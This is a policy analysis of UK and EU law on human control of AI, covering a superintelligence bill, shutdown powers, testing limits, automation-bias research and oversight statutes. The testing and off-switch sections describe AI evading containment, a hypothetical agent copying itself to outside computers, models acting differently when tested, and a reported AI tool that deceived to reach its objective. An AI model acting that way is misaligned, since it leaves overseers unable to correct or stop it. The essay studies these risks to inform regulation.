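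The Home Secretary would have to make regulations on the precautions developers must take to avoid materially improving these skills. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly worked towards superintelligence would commit an offence. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. A court would also normally order that the model be destroyed.

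The offence is wider than the bill's title suggests, because work designed to improve a precursor skill counts as work towards superintelligence. For example, a London security company might train a model to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, so that they can fix the weaknesses. The same skill would work without permission, so the company might be committing an offence that carries life imprisonment, and the draft says good intentions are no defence. An investment firm that trained a model to make money independently could have a similar problem.

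ControlAI could reply that nobody knows which improvement will be the dangerous one, so the law has to intervene early. That is a serious argument for requiring precautions, but a much less convincing one for threatening the security company's staff with life imprisonment.

The draft would also ban automated AI research, which Burnham described in November as a tipping point. The ban would apply if an AI system determines or materially influences the aims or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. Here the draft does not require the approval to be meaningful. A laboratory could ask one researcher to approve hundreds of experiments a day, leaving her in much the same position as the benefits officer with three minutes per claim.

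Some of the draft's powers don't depend on an offence. If a precursor skill approached a level that posed a material risk to national security, the Home Secretary could order a developer to stop or change its work for up to six months, and could renew the order after explaining why to Parliament. This emergency direction fills the gap in the shutdown amendment because it would cover unreleased models and could be used before an attack. It could be a useful law even without the ban.

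Parliament listed the bill for second reading on Friday 13 November. The Commons considers backbenchers' bills on Fridays and usually runs out of time for most of them. Pinsent Masons notes that such bills very rarely pass without government support. Ministers oppose this bill, and it has not become law.

### The Joint Committee's ban

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants Parliament to ban the most dangerous uses of AI, including developing systems able to evade effective human control. The ban would be part of a general AI Act, which the government has declined to promise. The committee's proposed oversight body would be the natural choice to enforce the ban.

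This ban is closer to the idea of loss of control than the superintelligence bill is, because a system could breach it by escaping from its developer, even if it posed no threat to the police or the army. But whether a system can evade control depends on the controls as well as the system. The same model might escape a badly configured test environment but not a well-built one. If the ban applied to models that could evade the controls around them, a developer could comply by improving its security without changing the model. If it applied to models that could evade the weakest controls anyone might use, it could cover many ordinary agents.

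Parliament could instead require developers to contain each model securely enough for its abilities, and ban models that nobody can contain. The business committee lists the lack of enforceable containment among the ten gaps it identifies, and requiring containment is probably the more practical place to start.

### Can a UK power reach a model hosted abroad?

Most of the leading AI models come from firms in the United States and China, which the business committee describes as outside the UK's jurisdiction. Sobel's shutdown power would work best on data centres in Britain. If a hospital in Leeds used a model running in Virginia, a UK minister would have no practical way to shut it down.

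ControlAI's draft would cover some work done abroad. Its offences apply if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the UK. A company whose staff in London designed a model and directed its training on servers in Texas could commit an offence. The company could avoid the law by moving those staff to California, and Britain would then lose the jobs without anyone being safer.

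The government has proposed a different approach in amendments that don't mention AI. Baroness Lloyd tabled a power to give "vendor-related directions" to providers of essential services or their suppliers. If a supplier's product creates a risk to national security, a minister could order the British customer to stop using it, disable it or modify it. According to the House of Lords amendment paper, the supplier can be based abroad and provide the service from abroad. A minister could, for instance, tell a water company to disconnect an American AI agent from its pumps without needing any power over the American firm.

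This power fits awkwardly with the September statement. The government said that Britain can't turn AI off while it was seeking a power to make some customers stop using it. The power might be slow to use in an emergency because ministers would first have to name the customer, or its type of business, in regulations, though they could do this urgently and seek Parliament's approval within 28 days. They would also have to consult the supplier where practicable, unless national security prevented it, and give the customer a reasonable time to comply.

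No domestic power works well against open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run. The business committee notes that Chinese companies are releasing more of these models, which are difficult to control once released. If a minister closed one data centre, thousands of copies could still be running elsewhere.

An international agreement could in principle restrict dangerous development in other countries before it caused harm. ControlAI's draft would oblige the government to seek one. The Associated Press reports that Burnham wants human control "at every level" of AI development to be part of his G20 compact. Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, and an agreement without the United States would leave out many of the leading developers.

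### Can anyone measure it before release?

It is much harder to show through testing that a model cannot evade control than to show that it can. Suppose testers put a model in a sealed environment 100 times and it never gets out. Its true failure rate could still be about 3% per run. At that rate, if customers used the model 10,000 times a day, it could evade control about 300 times a day. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

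Even those figures are reliable only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently once it is released. Pinsent Masons cites disclosures by AI companies and AISI that one AI tool used deception to achieve its objective. If deception can occur during ordinary tasks, testers can't assume that good behaviour is genuine.

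A law that banned release unless a developer proved its model could not evade control would ban nearly every model or accept inadequate proof. Banning release only after a model had failed a test would miss some dangerous models. ControlAI's draft takes a sensible middle course. Regulations under it could set thresholds for the precursor skills, and a result above a threshold would be evidence, but not conclusive evidence, of a material improvement.

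Some skills are easier to measure than others. Testers can build a practice network and see whether a model breaks into it, but they have to rely on simulations to study whether it would persuade a vulnerable person to self-harm, because a real test would be unethical. The tests also need to happen during training, not just before release, because a developer's own staff may use a model for months before customers see it.

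### Does an off switch give people meaningful control?

A shutdown power would give a minister authority and a means of intervening, which are two of the six conditions for meaningful control. It would also make clear who answers for the decision, since the minister would have to explain it to Parliament. In this respect it fits the democratic argument better than a switch only the developer can use.

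It does much less to give the minister information or time. If an agent started copying itself to outside computers at 2am, the data centre's staff might notice at 2.30am and call the department at 3am. Officials would then have to establish that the agent had compromised an important network and that a catastrophe was reasonably likely. If the minister signed the order at 6am, the agent would have had four hours to copy itself, and switching off the original might no longer achieve much. The staff who first noticed would be far better placed to stop it. They need clear instructions to do so, and an assurance that their employer won't punish them for a false alarm.

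For this reason, the secure channel and regular exercises in Sobel's amendment may be more useful than the power itself. The government could require both without giving itself the power to close anything.

An off switch gives people only partial control of a system, because it can't direct or correct the system. Sobel accepts that a kill switch has limits, and asked in PoliticsHome what the country would do about AI more capable than its best safety engineers. Against active loss of control, a switch works only if the system can't disable it or move beyond its reach, so developers have to build in that protection before they need it.

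Passive loss of control is a different problem, in which the off switch may work but nobody may dare to use it. If hospitals have relied on an AI system for five years to book operations and order medicines, and no longer have staff who can do the work, turning it off could kill patients. A minister would have the legal authority to stop the system but would be under great pressure to leave it running. The minister would be much freer to turn it off if the hospitals had kept enough trained staff to manage without it for a week.

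## Whether human overseers catch machine errors

A minister can order a shutdown only after somebody notices that something is wrong. Oversight rules for benefits, hiring and medicine also rely on people to notice and correct the machine's mistakes every day. Researchers have tested whether people do this, and the results are mostly discouraging.

A reviewer can let a wrong result through, or she can overturn a right one. Suppose the software gets a share *e* of cases wrong, she catches a share *c* of those errors, and she wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct results. Her work reduces the number of mistakes only if

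e × c > (1 − e) × f

If the software is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer catches 40% of its errors, she can overturn up to about 2% of its correct results before she does more harm than good. If engineers cut the error rate to 1% and she still catches 40% of errors, that limit falls to about 0.4%, or one in 250, so better software leaves her less room for mistakes. This calculation counts all errors as equal. A council that considers it worse to stop a family's money wrongly than to pay it wrongly would have to weight the two errors differently.

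### Programmers checking an AI agent

In an experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's work was correct in some tasks, visibly failed in others, and in others looked fine but was wrong (a silent defect). The researchers logged participants' actions, tracked their eyes and physiological signals, and asked how confident they were.

Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the silent defects. Many checked the work, but they either ran generic checks that produced no evidence about the fault or saw evidence of it and misread it. In a smaller preliminary study of 12 users, people accepted plausible output without examining it thoroughly and realised this only afterwards.

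Staff who are asked whether they review the agent's work properly may therefore give their employer sincere but wrong answers. Activity logs could also mislead, because a reviewer who runs five useless tests looks diligent. The study observed only 36 people on set tasks, so it can't show how many defects reach customers at a real software company, where a colleague may also read the code.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's finished output comes too late, because some of its actions are costly or irreversible. It proposes that people supervise the agent while it works. The reasoning is sound, but this supervision demands even more attention, which the programmers already had trouble focusing in the right place.

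### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medicine suits these experiments because researchers can choose cases with a known diagnosis and plant errors in the AI's advice. A trial that began in June 2025 did this with doctors who had received AI training. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, randomly divided into two groups. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* explains that one group received some erroneous recommendations from a large language model and the other received error-free advice. The doctors could choose whether to use the model. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports that physicians in a randomised trial of this kind showed significant automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong.

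*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar result from a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without help.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, each with a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

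Those figures probably overstate what happens in a clinic. Nearly a third of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, and the researchers had deliberately won the radiologists' trust beforehand. The figures also compare the radiologists' performance with good and bad advice, so they don't show how many of the same mammograms the radiologists would have got right without any advice.

One trial in real clinics found no sign that doctors adopted AI assessments directly. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot that helps patients move from primary care to a specialist. A statistical classifier could barely tell specialists' notes with the chatbot from those without it. This doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a bad suggestion.

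Doctors can also make too little use of a good system. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave one group of doctors a language model along with their usual resources, and a second group only the usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports the results for the 50 participants, who had an hour for up to six written cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

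That trial tested assistance rather than oversight, and it used GPT-4, which newer models have surpassed. But a reviewer who can't tell when the machine is more likely to be right will overturn correct results, and the formula allows for very few such reversals.

### Recruiters and lenders

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran a much larger experiment on hiring and lending, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They trained software to predict who would do well. Then they asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one person from each of 12 pairs, as if hiring them or lending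 to them.

Some of the professionals chose alone. Others received advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one.

The professionals didn't follow either the fair AI or the generic AI very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. But the advice did change who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians.

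Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. This is a problem for any regulator who measures oversight by how often people disagree with the software, because these reviewers would score well even though the results were still discriminatory.

The experiment isn't a good test of whether people notice a problem, because the researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. Participants also earned more if they chose a good performer, and the generic AI predicted performance more accurately (about 91%, against 85% for the fair one), so they had a small financial reason to accept its bias. The 13 who took part in follow-up interviews and workshops put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Reviewers who do this have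 the information and authority to object, but don't think objecting is their job.

Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own prejudices. The data only partly support this. Participants' stated preferences did affect their choices, but by the same amount whichever AI they had, or if they had none.

In the Commission's own summary, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes more modestly that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies still compare the fairness of human, AI and combined hiring decisions, so conclusions currently depend heavily on this one experiment, in which participants earned a few euros each.

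### Why people miss the errors

Automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when an officer stops an honest claimant's money because the score is high. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine didn't prompt them, as when nobody opens the file of a family that the council is underpaying. Requiring an official to approve every flagged case can only help with errors of commission.

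The strength of the bias depends a good deal on who takes part in the research. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Some studies of experts at their usual tasks did find it, but the evidence was much weaker. A lack of incentive may therefore explain much of the laboratory results. This is only partly reassuring, because a benefits officer with a daily target also has a reason to finish quickly.

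People pay less attention when a machine nearly always works. In the fatal Uber crash of 2018, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, according to The Parliament Magazine. The operator could have prevented the crash only by watching the road during the uneventful minutes before it.

People also lose skill, though more slowly, as they get less practice at the task. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't detect this, so the studies of programmers and doctors may understate the problem for someone who has supervised the same system for five years.

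Time pressure makes this worse. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, told the Financial Times that human overseers have many cases to get through on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *In the Media* (2025). A hurried reviewer will usually skip whatever takes longest, which is often checking the outside evidence that could have contradicted the machine's output.

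The most basic problem may be that overseers have too little independent information. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. An overseer who sees only an algorithm's score and the data behind it can check whether the score looks reasonable, but machine errors often look reasonable too.

### Facial recognition in London

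The Metropolitan Police's trials of live facial recognition show how several of these pressures combine to affect officers in practice. Cameras scanned people in the street, and software compared their faces with a watchlist. When it found a match, officers in a control room looked at the two pictures and decided whether the match was credible. If they thought it was, colleagues nearby stopped the person and checked their identity.

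For their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) watched the last six of ten test deployments from beginning to end. The software produced 42 matches that they could analyse. Officers accepted 26 and rejected 16. They lost four of the 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that 14 of the 22 had been wrongly matched and eight correctly.

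Officers accepted every match until midway through the third deployment that the researchers watched. The report's records of each alert show how much their decisions changed after that.

| | Matches | Accepted | People stopped | Right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first rejection | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| From the first rejection onwards | 35 | 19 | 15 | 7 |
| Total | 42 | 26 | 22 | 8 |

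The officers seem to have got better with practice, but the numbers are small, and the watchlists, locations and equipment were also changing. Early briefings hadn't helped. Officers heard that human judgement was critical, but in one briefing they also heard that the technology was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system".

Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene". The control room sometimes radioed a description to the street while officers were still discussing the match, so that colleagues wouldn't lose sight of the person. Every time this happened, officers tried to stop the person, even when the control room later rejected the match. At the last deployment, officers adopted a policy of intervening whenever those in the van disagreed.

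Cautious reviewers were sometimes wrong too. At that deployment, street officers with handheld devices made the decisive choice to stop someone at least five times. Three of the people they stopped were misidentified and two were wanted. The control room, which was more sceptical, had rejected the match for one of the wanted people and would have let that person go.

The trade magazine Police Professional reported that the Met attacked the findings. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, wrote that the force had commissioned the report, but the report itself records outside research funding. It also records that the force didn't use its right of reply to the draft.

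The headline figure of 81% inaccuracy needs care because it counts every unconfirmed match as an error. In 20 of those 34 cases, officers had rejected the match or lost the person. Only 14 matches were definitely wrong. The results also come from an older system, so they are weak evidence of how accurate the technology is now.

In the trials, at least 19% of the software's matches were correct, compared with 36% of the matches that led officers to stop someone, so the first human check, in the control room, probably removed some errors. Most of the people stopped had still been wrongly matched and had to prove their identity to the police. The check on the street worked much better because it gave officers new evidence, usually an identity document or a fingerprint, while the control room had only the two pictures the software had already compared.

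### People and machines together

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of many experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. It tended to do worse on decision-making tasks and better on tasks that involved creating something. It also tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

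This result has two implications for a council. Software probably helps an officer who would otherwise decide alone. But adding an officer to software that is better at the job than she is may make decisions less accurate. Most oversight rules concern this second case, and they usually assume that adding an officer improves accuracy.

Later medical research suggests better results are possible. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a subsequent randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care tasks. An average over older experiments doesn't show how well a particular team can work with a particular system.

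### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask of them. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing their problems. An agency that might have hesitated to buy a doubtful system can go ahead because a person will check its output, and if something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. The Department for Work and Pensions offered similar reassurance when it defended its fraud model by pointing to the caseworker.

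Green proposes that institutions justify a system in two stages before they use it. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and give empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review this case through a democratic process, and the agency couldn't adopt the algorithm without approval. A council that wanted fraud software would have to show, perhaps through a trial with its own staff, that officers with three minutes per claim catch more errors than they add. If they don't, the council would probably find out before any family lost money.

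This seems better than buying the software without first gathering evidence, but a small council may have nobody who can design such a trial. The software will also change after approval, so the evidence would go out of date. Democratic approval can be a weak protection for unpopular groups, since voters may accept a harsh fraud detection system that makes mistakes about other people. The proposal also applies only to government, not to private lenders or recruiters.

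Green's first claim is probably too sweeping as well. The research on experts doing their own work and the later facial recognition deployments suggest that some people can catch a useful share of errors. But this doesn't weaken his proposal much, because an agency with good reviewers could prove that they catch errors.

### Training, time and design

Supporters of human oversight reply that these studies mostly show bad oversight, and that institutions could train reviewers, give them fewer cases and design better screens. Some evidence supports this, but less than many policymakers seem to assume.

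Experience helps overseers catch machine errors. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. It is less clear that training in AI helps. The 2025 physician trial recruited doctors who already had such training, and the reported result suggests it didn't fully protect them. Research that Green cites also gives reason to doubt that training can eliminate automation bias.

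Knowing a little about AI may be worse than knowing nothing. Horowitz and Kahn asked members of the public in nine countries to identify aircraft, a task they chose for its relevance to security decisions, and offered them advice from an AI or a person. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew somewhat more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers behave similarly, a short introductory course could lead sceptics to trust the system too much.

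Limiting workload is the most obvious remedy, and perhaps the least tested. Most of these experiments varied the advice people received but not their workload, so they don't measure how many more errors an officer would catch with ten minutes instead of three. More time would at least let the officer open the file, but it wouldn't help much if the file contains only what the software has already used.

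Explanations are a popular remedy for automation bias, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they don't consistently reduce it and can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The format of the explanation may matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compares several formats in radiology because their effect on doctors' decisions was unclear.

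"Cognitive forcing" is more promising. It makes people think before they can rely on the machine, for example by having a recruiter write down her view of a candidate before she sees the machine's rank. Older studies found that this reduces over-reliance without removing it, and that users tend to dislike it.

Designers can let people step in while an AI agent is working. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) gives the example of Operator, an OpenAI agent that let users take over its web browser. It also cites an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which people and agents performed better when they worked together. The paper treats finding and defining an agent's errors as a separate problem, because users who don't know that a step went wrong have no reason to take over.

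The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study made two simpler requests, for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Guidance is easy to provide, but feedback is harder because a lender finds out when a borrower fails to repay but never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Reviewers therefore can't learn which refusals were mistaken unless the lender makes some loans against the software's advice or employers plant test cases with known answers.

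### Caseworkers, soldiers and people supervising agents

Laboratory experiments are the best way to find out what causes people to miss errors, because researchers decide who gets bad advice and know the right answer, but they are a poor guide to how often people miss errors at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises controlled research for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, and describes much of the other writing on oversight as conceptual. Participants may also see far more errors in an hour than a reviewer would see in a month, which could make them more alert than a reviewer who has stopped expecting any.

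Field observation captures practical problems, such as broken radios or a colleague who has already left the van. But observers can rarely count both the matches that operators wrongly accept and those they wrongly reject. Officers did not stop most of the people whom the Met's control room had rejected as matches, so nobody knows how many of them were wanted. A meta-analysis can show whether a result holds across many tasks, but its average depends on which tasks researchers have studied, and rare errors in long, dull shifts are expensive to study.

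Although neither the hiring experiment nor the police trials involved benefits, they are reasonable guides to how caseworkers behave under instructions and time pressure. The housing benefit figures are the best direct British evidence, but they do not show how often the reviewers themselves made errors.

Much less is known about soldiers. Horowitz and Kahn's participants were civilians looking at pictures, with no enemy and no lives at stake. Military training might make soldiers more careful, but a commander who wants 3,000 targets a day might make them less careful. Only tests with serving operators at combat speed could show which effect is stronger, and armed forces have little reason to publish bad results.

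Research on people supervising AI agents has barely begun, and most of it concerns programmers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* describes the methods and difficulties of software developers at work, which is useful for designing better tools but doesn't give an error rate. Code is also unusually easy to check, because a reviewer can run it and see what happens. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* could do this and still missed silent defects. Someone supervising an agent that negotiates with suppliers or arranges hospital appointments has no equivalent test, and may not learn of a mistake until a delivery fails to arrive or a patient misses an appointment.

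## Writing the requirement into law and checking compliance

Reviewers miss many errors and sometimes add their own, so an Act that only required a person to review each decision wouldn't achieve much. Drafters have four other options: set an open standard, list the conditions for control, ban systems that nobody can control, or accept that no human is in control and hold an organisation responsible for what the system does.

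### An open standard

An open standard, such as the test of "meaningful" involvement in UK data protection law, can suit very different decisions and outlast changes in technology.

The weakness is that the council may not learn what the word requires until a regulator or judge tells it, perhaps after years of wrongly stopping people's payments. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two opposite effects of vague oversight rules. Small firms with no compliance department may avoid AI because they can't tell whether using it would be legal. Other organisations may treat almost any arrangement as compliant and afterwards defend it as the best one possible. A council, for example, might say it could afford only three minutes per claim.

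An Act could make that defence harder by requiring organisations to write down, before they switch a system on, what the reviewer will do and why that is enough. This would stop them from inventing reasons after a complaint, though the reasons they write down could still be bad.

### A list of conditions

The best-known list is in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and public administration. The Act calls the developer the "provider". Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. They can build controls into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

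- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

In the benefits office, a "safe state" would probably mean that payments continue while officers check the claims by hand. If switching off the fraud software froze every claim it had flagged, families would still go without money even though the stop button had worked.

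Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) lists the main ones: follow the provider's instructions, give oversight to competent people and support them, monitor the system, and suspend its use and tell those concerned if a risk appears. The overseers must also have the necessary training and authority. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and public authorities must register.

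Together the two articles cover most of the six conditions for meaningful control, but neither explicitly requires that overseers have enough time for the review. A court might read that requirement into the duty to support overseers.

Lists also encourage box-ticking. The benefits software could display a warning about automation bias and have an override button, and the officer could have attended a training course. An auditor could tick every item even if the officer still had only three minutes per claim. A longer list helps only up to a point. Langer and colleagues note that it could be extended for ever, with items such as the skills each overseer needs and the maximum length of a shift.

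#### The two-person check

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

If each reviewer wrongly accepts three in every ten false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only nine in a hundred. But two officers comparing the same blurred pictures will tend to make the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. In the London police trials, the check that worked best used new evidence, such as an identity document.

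EU or national law can also exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person rule where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A football ground checking for banned fans might therefore need two reviewers where the police need only one, even though a wrong match by the police can lead to an arrest.

#### When the duties start

None of these duties applies yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, which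 gives firms a reason to launch early.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will apply to a British company that sells hiring software in the EU, but not to a British council using software in the UK. No court or regulator has yet had to apply the article, so nobody will be able to say how well it works for some time.

### A ban on systems nobody can control

A ban can prevent harm before a system reaches anyone, and it doesn't depend on how carefully a reviewer works. The main British example is the Joint Committee on Human Rights' proposal to prohibit AI that can evade human control. Article 14 has a similar effect on a smaller scale, because a provider can't lawfully sell a high-risk system in the EU if people can't oversee it effectively.

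Bans on AI systems without human control tend to fail when the law doesn't define control. If a stop button is enough, almost every system passes, including one whose supervisor doesn't know when to press it. If somebody must be able to correct each action in time, the ban covers ships' missile defences and driverless taxis, whose passengers can't correct anything. Some of those systems may be safer than the people they replace. A ban therefore suits systems that could do catastrophic harm and that nobody can contain, but it suits few others.

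### Making an organisation answer for the machine

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets a car drive with no human in control, as long as a company takes responsibility for it. The car must pass a "self-driving test", meaning it can travel autonomously, safely and legally in the places and conditions specified in its authorisation. It travels "autonomously" only if its equipment controls it and nobody is watching the car or the road in order to intervene immediately.

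Under that definition, a firm cannot call a car self-driving if it relies on a person to catch the car's mistakes. A law like this would therefore not have protected the operator in the fatal Uber crash of 2018, because her job was to watch the road.

Ministers must write a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". For every authorised vehicle, a public register will name an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer. This organisation has general responsibility for ensuring the vehicle continues to pass the test, and it must have the money and competence to do so. If no one in the car is ready to take over, ministers can require a licensed operator to detect and deal with problems during the journey.

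#### The person in the driving seat

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person who could take over is the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, she is not criminally liable for how it drives, but she can still be prosecuted over her own condition, for example if she is drunk.

The car may be able to ask her to take control, which the Act calls a transition demand. She must have long enough to prepare and take over, whereas the Uber operator had 0.2 seconds. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime. When the time runs out, it must alert her again and deal safely with the situation if she doesn't respond. Her immunity then ends, unless the offence happens because the car failed to deal safely with her lack of response. In effect, the Act puts into law the rule that responsibility should not exceed a person's ability to act.

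#### Enforcement and weaknesses

Ministers can suspend an authorisation without the company's consent, even while still investigating a suspected breach. Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation* lists milder sanctions, including fines and notices ordering a company to comply or provide redress. A company that gives ministers false safety information, or withholds information it has to provide, commits an offence. So does the individual nominated as responsible for that information, unless they can prove they took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or fourteen if accurate and complete information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone.

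Those penalties matter because ministers will rely heavily on what companies tell them about safety. The user-in-charge may also have to rely on the company. To claim immunity, she must prove that the car was driving itself and, normally, that any period for taking over had not ended. The best evidence is in the car's data, which the company may hold. The Act allows ministers to make companies share information, but they would need to use that power in a way that helps her.

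Victims don't have to wait for the criminal case to get compensation. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* explains that a 2018 Act had already confirmed insurers' role in compensating people hurt in accidents involving automated vehicles.

Most of this is not yet in operation. The part of the Act that sets up authorisation was still not in force in June 2026, and ministers can't authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the safety principles. According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a consultation on ten draft principles was due to close on 9 September, and full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027. However, the rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect early, on 15 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2)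 Regulations 2026*.

Transferring responsibility works for cars partly because people broadly agree on what a good driver does and can count crashes. A similar law for benefits might let software decide simple claims if its supplier could show that the software made fewer mistakes than a careful and competent officer, and took responsibility for the remaining mistakes. Claimants would still need a person who could correct mistakes. Such a law would be much harder to write for decisions about whether a parent should keep a child, because nobody could agree on the error rate.

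### What the Council of Europe convention asks for

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The UK has signed but not ratified it, according to Rijo, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an AI Bill to give it full effect.

Under the convention, states must make sure that oversight is adequate for the context and the risk, and that somebody is accountable when AI harms human rights, democracy or the rule of law. They must make sure that systems that could significantly affect human rights are documented, so that people can challenge decisions that relied on them, and must give those people a way to complain. They must also make sure that risks are assessed repeatedly, and must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

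These duties cover public authorities and private firms acting for them. For other firms, each state chooses whether to apply the convention's obligations or deal with the risks in another way. The convention does not cover national defence.

Most of the convention is made up of open-ended standards, so a government could ratify it and say that existing law already complies. Ratification alone wouldn't give benefits claimants a new right they could enforce in a British court, since treaties don't change UK law until Parliament legislates. The convention would be most useful as a minimum standard that critics could hold ministers to.

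### Who should carry the duty

The council can't add a feature that the contractor left out of the software, such as a display of the facts behind a score, and the contractor doesn't control how many claims the council gives its officer each day.

A sensible law would divide duties between the developer and the deployer. The developer would have to supply the controls, test them and disclose the system's limits. The deployer would have to provide the people, time and authority to use the controls. The EU does roughly this. The *Obligations of providers and deployers* page of a legal database reproduces the rule that providers must ensure their systems meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14.

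Contracts that pass liability on to deployers can undo this division, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights has criticised them. Parliament could make a contract term unenforceable when the term moves the developer's duty to a customer who cannot perform it.

A contractor can also use the instructions for use to shift blame, for example by writing "review every flag thoroughly" in the manual and later pointing out that the council hadn't done so. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says that how closely someone followed the instructions will matter if the technology causes harm. The law could require the contractor to state the conditions under which it tested human review. If the manual said that reviewers in the tests had 15 minutes per claim, a council that allowed three minutes would know it was operating outside the tested conditions.

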